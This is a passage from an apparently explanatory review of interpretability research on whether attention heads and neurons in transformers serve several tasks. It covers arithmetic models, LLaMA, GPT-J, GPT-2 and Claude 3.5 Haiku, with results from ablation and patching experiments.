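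One mixed model inherited 48 useful nodes from its addition model. After training, 88 per cent of them (about 42) were used for addition, 83 per cent (about 40) for subtraction with a positive answer and 60 per cent (about 29) for subtraction with a negative answer. Since there are only 48 in total, at least 34 must be used for both addition and positive-answer subtraction, and at least 15 for all three classes. The overlap could be much larger.

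A mixed model that shares nodes between addition and subtraction can still use more nodes than two separate models combined. An eight-digit mixed model trained from scratch used 168 nodes, while an eight-digit addition model used 57 and the subtraction model with the lower count of the two tested used 91, for a total of 148. At six digits, however, a mixed model used 80 nodes and a pair of separate models used 104. The mixed models had more layers and heads, which may explain some of the difference.

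A map of a six-digit mixed model shows how the work is laid out. When the model has produced the hundreds digit and is about to produce the tens digit, its four first-layer heads have these roles:

| First-layer head | Subtasks at this position |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | Carry and both kinds of borrow from the units column |
| Heads 1 and 2, together | Sum, difference and reversed difference in the tens column |
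| Head 3 | Operator and sign |

For a column with 7 and 4, heads 1 and 2 would supply 1, 3 and 7, whichever class the question belongs to. One token later, the model is about to produce the units digit, which needs no carry or borrow, and head 0 reads the operator and the sign instead. Head 0 therefore produces parallel outputs at one position and changes its function between positions, so the name "the carry head" would describe only some of its nodes.

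At the first token, the model uses the leading digit to guess the sign of a subtraction, before it has enough information to determine it. With random numbers of equal length, a first number that starts with 8 is the larger one about 85 per cent of the time. The model relies on this clue even though it is sometimes wrong, which makes a very low error rate harder to reach.

### Three results, or just two digits?

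Ablation cannot establish that a head writes the answer digits for the sum, the difference and the reversed difference. If removing the head causes errors in all three, it might write all three digits, or it might only fetch the two input digits that a later part uses to compute them. In the second case, the head would have a general function, because it would fetch digits in the same way for every class of question.

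A head whose attention weights do not depend on the digits cannot write the finished sum digit on its own. Its output is one quantity that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second, so the value for (7, 4) plus the value for (0, 0) must equal the value for (7, 0) plus the value for (0, 4). The sum digit breaks this rule, because 1 + 0 does not equal 7 + 4. Adding a second head of the same kind does not help. Reducing 11 to 1 requires an MLP or attention that varies with the digits.

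Such heads could still write the sum and difference, 11 and 3, in separate directions, like the invented arithmetic head described earlier. But 11 and 3 contain the same information as the digits 7 and 4, since half their sum is 7 and half their difference is 4. Whether we say the heads compute both results or pass on both digits is therefore partly a choice of coordinates. The heads have parallel outputs in a meaningful sense only if later layers treat the sum and difference as separate signals.

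*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer that is easier to classify. It adds numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as they do on a clock, and the question can give the numbers directly or as the values of variables. The attention pattern in its second layer finds the relevant values, and that layer's OV matrix and MLP then add them. The vectors that enter the MLP are much more alike when variable and constant questions are matched than when they are shuffled. The model thus uses one addition circuit as a general function for both kinds of question, with no second result to discard.

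### How the model selects the answer

The invented network from earlier selects its answer with a switch, a single number for "plus" or "minus" that turns off the neuron carrying the unwanted result. Large language models must also select among tasks when given an instruction. Quirke and colleagues tested whether a six-digit mixed model contains such a switch.

They first used activation patching to copy the full state that enters the final combiner from an addition question into a subtraction question. The final combiner is the last-layer part that turns the collected information into an answer digit. For example, a successful patch from 370 + 140 into 370 − 140 would change the tens digit from 3 to 1. The patched model produced the addition digit 96% of the time.

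The combiner's weights are the same in both runs, so a single combiner can finish both operations. The experiment shows less about how selection works, because a full patch copies the whole state, including the digits, the carries, any record of the operator and any answer that earlier parts have already selected. The patch shows that the difference between the operations is present at this point in the network, but not what form it takes.

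The researchers therefore tried a much smaller change, pushing the state along a single "operator direction". This should have been enough if the operator worked as a simple switch, but it flipped none of the answers. They conclude that selection is spread over many dimensions. A failed push is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another direction or a stronger push might have worked. Still, the full patch succeeded almost every time, so a one-number switch at this point in the model looks unlikely.

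Carries and borrows have a simpler arrangement, in which the two kinds of subtraction share much the same borrow signal and addition has a largely separate carry signal. The borrow directions for the two kinds of subtraction had a cosine of about 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees), while the carry direction had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the borrow direction (78 degrees). This makes arithmetic sense, since a borrow takes one away from the next digit whatever the sign of the answer, while a carry adds one. The small overlap between the carry and borrow directions would still cause some interference unless later weights corrected for it.

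These directions are better evidence for parallel outputs than the ablations are. Some part of the model has to compute the carry and the borrow from the digits, and the model represents these two yes-or-no results in different directions. There would be no reason to expect this if the model only passed the raw digits along until the last layer.

### The heads that ablation missed

Quirke and colleagues also checked whether their maps were complete by keeping the nodes on the map and destroying the information in all the others. Addition still worked, but subtraction got worse in the six-digit and eight-digit mixed models. Some nodes that had looked useless must have been contributing to subtraction.

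The missing nodes included a group of last-layer heads that deliver borrow information to the position that needs it. These heads are redundant, so ablating one node at a time shows no damage, and all of them get left off the map. When Quirke and colleagues restored a small group of these heads, subtraction recovered.

They supported this explanation by decoding what the heads' OV circuits write and by swapping the group's outputs between questions. If the counts of inherited nodes come from ablating one node at a time, the true proportions that serve subtraction could be higher than 83 and 60 per cent because of the same redundancy.

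The mixed models have only about 10 million parameters and are trained only on arithmetic, with one digit per token. The selection experiments used one model, trained with one seed. The evidence for redundant borrow heads is slightly stronger because they appeared in models of two sizes, and the broad pattern of shared nodes appeared in many more models. But another model could share the same nodes and select its answers differently. Repeating the "operator direction" test on the other mixed models would help show whether distributed selection is typical.

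### Shared arithmetic heads in language models

Addition and subtraction also share heads in models that learned from ordinary text. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the correct answer, and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the heads mattered much. The important heads were almost the same for addition and subtraction, though their effects differed in size. Multiplication and division involved more heads.

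As in the small models, different heads attended to the numbers and to the operator. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 (numbered by layer, then head) attended mainly to the numbers, while heads 11.8 and 14.2 attended mainly to symbols and words such as "+", "minus" and "times". All four were also among the five heads that mattered for exponentiation. After layer 17, the MLPs' outputs moved steadily closer to the correct answer.

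Knocking out the key heads cut accuracy by about 70 per cent on simple calculations and, in relative terms, by 66 per cent on SVAMP, a set of word problems. Accuracy on a test of humanities questions fell only from 42.9 to 42.6 per cent, so the model had not lost its language ability in general.

This sharing looks more like a general function than like parallel outputs. A head that fetches the two numbers would be useful for every operation without calculating anything itself. The experiment also favours such heads, because Zhang and colleagues compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to", which identifies heads that respond to the presence of a calculation. Finding heads that distinguish one operation from another would require comparing "42 plus 34" with "42 minus 34".

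The model uses additional heads for harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, six of the ten most important heads were also among the top ten for simple calculations. Knocking out those six cut accuracy by 56 per cent on the simple calculations and 52 per cent on GSM8K. Knocking out the other four cut accuracy on GSM8K by 26 per cent but barely affected the simple calculations. Those four attended mostly to text, which suggests that they help the model read the problem.

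Yet a head that several operations use can matter much more for one than for another. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) removed the heads of Llama-7B, an earlier model in the same family, one at a time by setting their weights to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) on two-digit problems. The head numbers do not correspond to those in LLaMA2-7B.

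| Head removed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| 17.22 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 16.1 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| 15.9 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| 14.19 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

Yu and Ananiadou describe the heads as specialised in distinct operations. Head 14.19 fits that description well, since removing it ruins division and leaves addition and subtraction almost intact. Head 17.22 fits less well, because it matters most for addition but removing it also lowers performance on subtraction by 22 percentage points. Removing head 16.1 lowers performance by 15 points on subtraction and 5 on addition. These last two heads could reasonably be called either "specialised" or "shared", depending on how large a drop one treats as negligible.

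Yu and Ananiadou compared later MLP neurons with and without head 17.22 to see what the head contributes. For the prompt "3+5=", one of the most important neurons promotes "8", "eight" and the word for eight in several other languages. Its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95 when they removed the head. Disabling the 99 neurons that mattered most in each case reduced the model's accuracy on one-digit additions and subtractions to zero. So the head helps activate the neurons that produce the answer in both operations. It could supply the numbers, a partial result for the operation in question, or results for both operations.

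Llama-3-8B, a later model, also sends arithmetic information through a small set of heads. *All for One* (2025), which includes problems such as A + B − C, reports that accuracy stayed above 98 per cent with 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 removed. The remaining five heads were enough to transfer the information, but this does not show that any of them does two different calculations.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies neurons in late layers that serve the same operation in symbols, computer code and word problems. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer, with attention and the earlier layers intact, brought performance close to that of the full model. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect. Because the neurons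 were identified by their reuse across formats within one operation, these results do not show whether one neuron can serve both addition and subtraction.

### The "mixed" heads of GPT-J

Some heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, do seem to write several numbers at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the model represents a number $a$ partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. Each circle has a period $T$ and contributes the coordinates

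$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

They call the combination a helix. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, since 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point. In problems of the form $a + b$, the model starts with helices for $a$ and $b$ and later builds one for the answer.

Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 of the 20 as heads that move the $a$ and $b$ helices to the last token, where MLPs use them. Another five write the helix for $a + b$ directly to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, are "mixed" heads that output the helices for $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, mostly for later MLPs. These four also receive information from earlier heads and MLPs, so they may help to build the answer.

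Kantamneni and Tegmark wanted as few mixed heads as possible, so they forced heads into the two simpler classes until the approximation became too poor, which left four mixed heads. With these four, their description recovered almost 80 per cent of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs, compared with 70 per cent when it had no mixed heads. The simpler classes also restrict where a head's output can go, since an $a + b$ head in their description can affect only the final logits. Some of the improvement could therefore come from allowing more routes through the network, rather than from allowing more numbers in one output.

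Even taken at face value, GPT-J's mixed heads differ from the heads in the small arithmetic models. They carry the inputs and the result of one addition, all of which may be useful for that problem. The small models' heads supply material for a sum and two differences, although any question needs only one of the three. GPT-J is therefore evidence that a head in a language model can write several number codes together, but not that it prepares answers the prompt doesn't need.

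The model uses the same number code for both operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's state at the token for $a$ with their fitted helix and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer. For $a + b$, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. For $a - 23$, the helix raised it by 7.05, compared with 7.45. But they traced individual heads only for addition, so the result does not show that the mixed heads also take part in subtraction.

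A circular code would make it easy for the two operations to share further steps. On a dial with ten positions, starting at 7 and turning forward by 4 leads to 1, while turning back by 4 leads to 3. Starting at 4 and turning back by 7 leads to 7. These are the sum, difference and reversed difference digits from the small models. The trigonometric identities are just as close, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles for the two numbers:

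$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\cos(\alpha - \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A network that had computed the two products on the right could get either answer by changing one sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the first identity for addition, but they could not isolate the step in the model. One could investigate further by giving the four mixed heads a subtraction prompt. If the heads wrote the helix for $a - b$ instead of the one for $a + b$, they would have a switched function. If they wrote both helices regardless of the operator, they would have the parallel outputs that Quirke and colleagues describe.

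## Do attention heads in language models do many things, or one thing in many settings?

Some attention heads in language models switch between rules with nothing obvious in common, while others have one general function that looks like several jobs until someone finds a single description that fits them all. How many heads belong in each group depends heavily on how broad a description can be and still count as one function.

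### Heads with unrelated behaviours

Researchers studying how a small four-layer model without MLPs completes code found an early sign that heads can switch between behaviors. Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) attended to recent tokens at some positions and acted as an induction head at others. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, as with "Mary" and "Sue" in the earlier example.

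In 2023 the researchers recorded the head's attention on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each position from which the head attended. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of its attention. Attending to recent tokens was the most common behaviour, but many rows fitted no category. About 87 per cent of rows at new lines indented by three or seven spaces remained unclassified. The researchers believe that in most of these the head attends to a line with a bigger indentation.

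They then wrote code-like prompts for three behaviours and disabled the head at one position at a time by making it attend only to the marker at the start of the text. The table shows the effect at the position where each behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
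| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Disabling the head at other positions made little difference. This experiment is therefore more informative than removing the head everywhere, because it links each effect to one attention pattern at one position. The three patterns could still come from a single rule, and the researchers could not work out how the head's weights produce them.

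Luger and colleagues describe a cleaner case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied an early-layer head that helps compute the width of the current line by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also joins the pieces of years and long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

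Behaviours that look different to a reader might still come from the same computation in the head. One test of this took the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its largest outputs, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters. But the directions with the most variation need not affect the attention scores, so clusters can appear where the head makes no distinction. PCA can also miss a distinction that depends on directions with less variation.

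The head's weights provide some further support. Luger and colleagues passed a feature that represents years through the QK circuit and found that the features most closely related to it were all about years. The separate clusters count against merging two of the behaviours into a single rule, such as "attend to the earlier piece of the same word or number", and that rule would not explain the newlines.

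Even here, the list of behaviours does not fully describe the head. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. Neither its attention patterns nor its feature interactions had revealed this limit, and the researchers do not explain it. To test more directly whether the head has separate functions, they suggest replacing it with three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that the three together reproduce its output.

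Other heads have behaviours that are only partly related. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly promotes the next item in a sequence, as in "Tuesday" after "Monday". It also promotes tokens greater than an earlier one and acronyms of earlier words, and sometimes copies an earlier token. Promoting the next number and promoting a greater number could be one broad function, since the next number is always greater, but acronyms are much harder to fit into it.

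### Heads that may have one broad function

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is called the "answer selection head" because, in multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct option and copies its label. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. Instead, they found tasks such as choosing a sentiment label and continuing a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a signal that the model was about to produce that content. The head's OV circuit then copied the content.

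The features involved were different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurred with the key feature for sentiment, which could mean that the head has many functions that share a template. But when Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, the features that ended up closest to it were other markers of relevant content. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's weights bring them together. PCA also showed one continuous cloud rather than clusters.

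Their best guess is that the head has one function, though they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test, since many heads that copy could be said to copy relevant content.

A third head shows that a precise rule can be too narrow. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this mean to −0.47, while the mean for cities elsewhere is about zero, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

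On ordinary text the rule was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a", so the head was still following the rule by attending from a country to something that did not belong to it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. But other examples were not about places, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

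### Moving a function to another prompt

The best causal evidence for a general function comes from Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave the open model Llama-70B prompts containing a list and a request for an item of a certain kind, such as a fruit. At the last token, the queries of certain heads encode the condition "is a fruit", and those heads attend to the items that satisfy it.

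To test this, the researchers copied the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. If the queries carry the condition, the model should pick the fruit in the new list. It did so in 86 per cent of cases. The copying still worked in 80 per cent of cases when the original list contained no fruit, so the queries were not just carrying the original answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for either kind of item that worked in 65 per cent of cases.

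The researchers identified these heads using only categories of objects, then tried the same heads on other conditions:

| Condition | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The failure on rhymes shows that the heads' general function is limited to selecting items by meaning, and doesn't cover every property a question might name. The heads also lose most of their influence when the question comes before the list, because the model can then mark each item as suitable or unsuitable as it reads. A small change in wording can therefore change which mechanism the model relies on for the same task.

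These results apply to a group of 79 heads, less than 2 per cent of the total. Copying the query of just one head was often not enough to change the answer. Preventing the whole group from reading the prompt at the last token cut accuracy to 22.5 per cent on prompts the model normally got right. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 99.6 per cent. On counting matching items, accuracy stayed at 89.8 per cent even with the group of 79 blocked, so the model must have another way to do most of that task.

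Similar transfers do not work for every head that matters to a task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in Qwen2.5-7B mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. After ablation, restoring the head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage, which might suggest that the head carries the operation.

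Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts for the same operation raised it by 1.338. The activation seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. The full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none produced a clean transfer. These results do not contradict those for filter heads, since Quirke patched much smaller groups and did not copy their queries. But they show that repairing a task in the original prompt is weak evidence that a head carries an operation the model could use elsewhere.

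### The same heads for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The name task is to complete text such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a ring to" with "Anna". The colour task is to give the colour of one of three listed objects, such as a blue pen, a black hat and a yellow cup.

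In the name task, some heads detect that "Ben" appears twice. Three inhibition heads use this to write a signal against "Ben", and mover heads then attend to "Anna" instead and copy that name. A negative mover head also directly lowers the score of "Ben". In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier. Three content-gatherer heads pass this information to the mover heads, which copy a colour.

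Path patching identified 32 heads that were important for at least one task, and 25 of them were important for both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head mattered only for names, and the three content-gatherer heads mattered only for colours. This large overlap does not show whether a shared head does the same thing in both tasks.

In the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention across all the colours. Based on the name circuit, Merullo and colleagues predicted that if these heads have the same function in both tasks, pointing them at the wrong colours would make the mover heads avoid those colours.

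The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. As predicted, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Since the researchers had not altered the mover heads directly, these changes show that the mover heads use the inhibition heads' signal in the same way for colours as for names, which counting shared heads could not have shown.

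The rise in accuracy is less impressive by itself, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. Changing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was almost bound to help. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, which is better evidence for a shared function because most of the effect passes through the mover heads.

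The repair also tests only half of each inhibition head. Because it fixes the attention weights, it bypasses the QK circuit and tests only what the OV circuit writes and how later heads respond. In the name task, the inhibition heads attend to a name because it appears twice, whereas in the colour task they attend to colours that appear only once. The evidence therefore supports the view that what these heads write has a general function, but not yet that the way they select where to attend is general too.

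Forcing attention has also revealed heads with several uses in translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads in small EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. One EuroLLM head improved performance on the ContraPro test when researchers directed its attention to either a useful context word or the token after it. The paper suggests that the outputs of these heads share a part that helps with several tasks, but warns that the overlap could result from examining only a limited set of relations between words. The shared part remains a hypothesis because there is no prediction about later heads like the one for the mover heads.

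### Heads that help one task and oppose another

A head that raises the correct answer's score in one task and lowers it in another may not have switched functions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) describes such a head in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B, and the model had to infer the rule and label a fifth pair. In one set of tasks, the rule was a comparison, such as "A if the sum is more than 7". In the other, it depended on whether the sum was divisible by some number.

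Wang looked for heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples. Some, called writers, raised the score of the correct label relative to the wrong one. Others, called cancellers, lowered it. Removing six cancellers raised accuracy on the comparison rules from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. The gain was modest, and the model did little better than guessing, but removing the cancellers also helped with the other set of rules and in two larger Pythia models.

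Ablating writers and cancellers together can also hide their separate effects. For the comparison rules in Pythia-410M, removing the writers reduced the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so testing only the combined group would have made these heads seem unimportant.

Head L11.H4 made the largest direct contribution against the correct label in both sets of rules. It helped slightly when the model had to give antonyms, where removing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.109). Removing it made almost no difference when the model had to name capital cities.

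Removing all six cancellers for the comparison rules had a much larger effect, lowering the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56. L11.H4 cannot account for most of this by itself. It is one of three heads in the group that were also the only cancellers for the divisibility rules, and removing just those three barely changed the antonym answers. Most of the effect must have come from the other three heads, or from combinations that included them.

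A head that opposes the correct answer in one setting and supports it in another may be following the same rule in both. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small, which had looked like a "negative head" on narrow tasks because it lowered the correct answer's score. They found that its main role is to prevent too much copying. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score.

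For the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the correct answer appears earlier in the text, so the head makes it less likely. The head does the same thing in both cases, but its effect on accuracy depends on whether the correct answer repeats an earlier word.

Copy suppression might also explain L11.H4. The correct label in the rule tasks has usually appeared among the examples, and almost all of the head's direct contribution against that label came from the positions of the example labels. The correct antonym has usually not appeared before. But neither has the correct capital city, and removing L11.H4 hardly affected those answers. Wang did not test this explanation, so whether the head has a switched function remains open.

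### How many heads do only one thing?

Two surveys of whole models found very few heads with one function, but they defined a function differently. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer. Each feature direction $d_i$ then consists of one piece for every head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

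$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the piece for head $k$ and the bars denote its length. An annotator looked at the ten features with the highest share for each head and judged whether they were related.

In 14 of the 144 heads (9.7 per cent), all ten features seemed related. Another eight heads (between 5 and 6 per cent) had only one or two exceptions, four had two clear groups of features, and the remaining 118 had more varied features. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of heads do several things, counting all but the first 14. The figure falls to about 85 per cent if the eight heads with one or two exceptions also count as having one function.

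The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. It seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. On prompts for each task, removing this head increased the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, but ablation cannot rule out that it performs the same operation in both.

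Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because ten features can miss some of a head's roles. That is true if one accepts how the annotator grouped the features, but a broader grouping would reduce the count. For example, the ten main features of head 5.10 all promote words that fit the context, but some of the contexts are unrelated. The annotator counted these features as several functions, although Kissane and colleagues say the head could reasonably be considered a general "context" head.

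The method could also misclassify a head like the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as doing many things. The method's features describe what a head writes, and a head that copies relevant content would write many unrelated things. The annotator could recognise induction as a common pattern behind features for different words because researchers already knew about induction. An unfamiliar general function would be easier to miss.

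Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, instead classified all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B by where they attend in passages from four novels. Oskin assigned the attention at each position to one of twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to a token 17 to 64 positions back, or to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Oskin excluded "sinks", which are tokens, such as the one at the start of the text, that heads attend to when they have nothing to retrieve. Sinks received about 60 per cent of all attention.

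Only one head was nearly pure, meaning that almost all of its remaining attention went to one operation. Another 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation received 23 per cent of that attention. The number of nearly pure heads depends heavily on how the operations are grouped. When Oskin merged them into four broader families, the same attention weights gave 191 nearly pure heads, all concentrating on nearby tokens.

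| Survey | What counts as one thing | Heads that do one thing |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | The annotator sees the ten main output features as related | 14 of 144 |
| Oskin, Mistral-7B, twelve operations | Almost all attention outside the sinks goes to one kind of position | 1 of 1,024 |
| Oskin, Mistral-7B, four families | Almost all attention outside the sinks goes to one broad family of positions | 191 of 1,024 |

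Where a head attends is a poor guide to how many functions it has. A head that always attends to the fruit in a list may attend 5 tokens back in one prompt and 100 in another, so Oskin's method would count several operations. The method would make the opposite error with the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would count joining the parts of a year and joining the parts of a word as one operation, because both usually involve the previous token. Oskin also used only prose, where behaviours specific to code or lists would rarely appear, and did not ablate any heads in the survey.

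These surveys are good evidence that few heads have a single narrow role. They are much weaker evidence about how many heads have a single broad role, because neither tested whether a more general rule could predict the behaviour that looked mixed.

### Measuring how much one rule explains

McDougall and colleagues tested a rule for head L10H7 by removing everything the head did except copy suppression and measuring how much of the head's effect remained on ordinary web text. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the source token.

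They compared the resulting predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The proportion of the head's effect that the rule explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average when the head's direct effect on the output has gone entirely. A perfect description would score 100 per cent, and copy suppression scored 76.9 per cent. In the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it scored 88.1 per cent.

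In separate tests of the rule's two halves, limiting only which source tokens the head could use preserved 95.2 per cent of its effect, while limiting only what it could write preserved 81.1 per cent. The rule is therefore more accurate about where the head needs to attend than about what it writes. The remaining output could belong to a second function, or copy suppression could involve more than lowering one token's score.

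## Do single neurons serve several tasks?

Single neurons do serve several tasks, but they are much less flexible than attention heads because a neuron's output always lies along one line. In large language models, related tasks share many of their most important neurons, while unrelated tasks share few, though still far more than expected by chance. The measured overlap also depends on the method used to select the neurons.

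### What a prompt can change about a neuron

A neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, constant $b$ and non-linear function $\sigma$ reads the stream vector $x$ and writes

$$\sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Training sets the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and after that it stays the same for every prompt. The prompt changes only the number in front.

Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input directions. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a neuron writes

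$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the two products are 4 and 3, the neuron writes 11.8 times its output vector. If they are 4 and −3, it writes −11.8 times that vector. If they are −4 and 3, it writes −0.2 times the vector, so it is almost off. A gated neuron can therefore reverse the vector it writes, but it cannot otherwise change the vector's direction.

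Some neurons activate positively on one kind of input and negatively on a quite different kind. Arora and colleagues describe one in layer 30 that is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, in layer 19, is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

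An attention head's output can vary much more than a neuron's because it depends on the content the head attends to. The mover heads of GPT-2 Medium, for example, write a name in one task and a colour in another. A neuron can fire for unrelated reasons, but its output is always a multiple of the same vector. If it plays different roles in two tasks, the difference must come from what makes it fire or from what later layers do with its output.

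A neuron can produce parallel outputs for different tasks only in a weak sense. For example, a neuron's output vector might raise the score of "Paris" and also the scores of common French words. The first effect might help answer a geography question and the second might help continue a letter written in French, but the neuron always produces both effects in the same proportion. Other components have to separate them by cancelling or ignoring the unwanted one.

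### Phrase neurons and context neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues presented early evidence from language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by training classifiers that each took only a few neurons as input.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons that fire on compound words such as "social security" but not on "social" or "security" in other pairs. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

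A later layer can still recover the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly, but the three share few of these other triggers, so adding their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This resembles the averaging in Hänni and colleagues' construction, which works only when few features are present at once. Two-token phrases meet that condition well because only one can end at any position.

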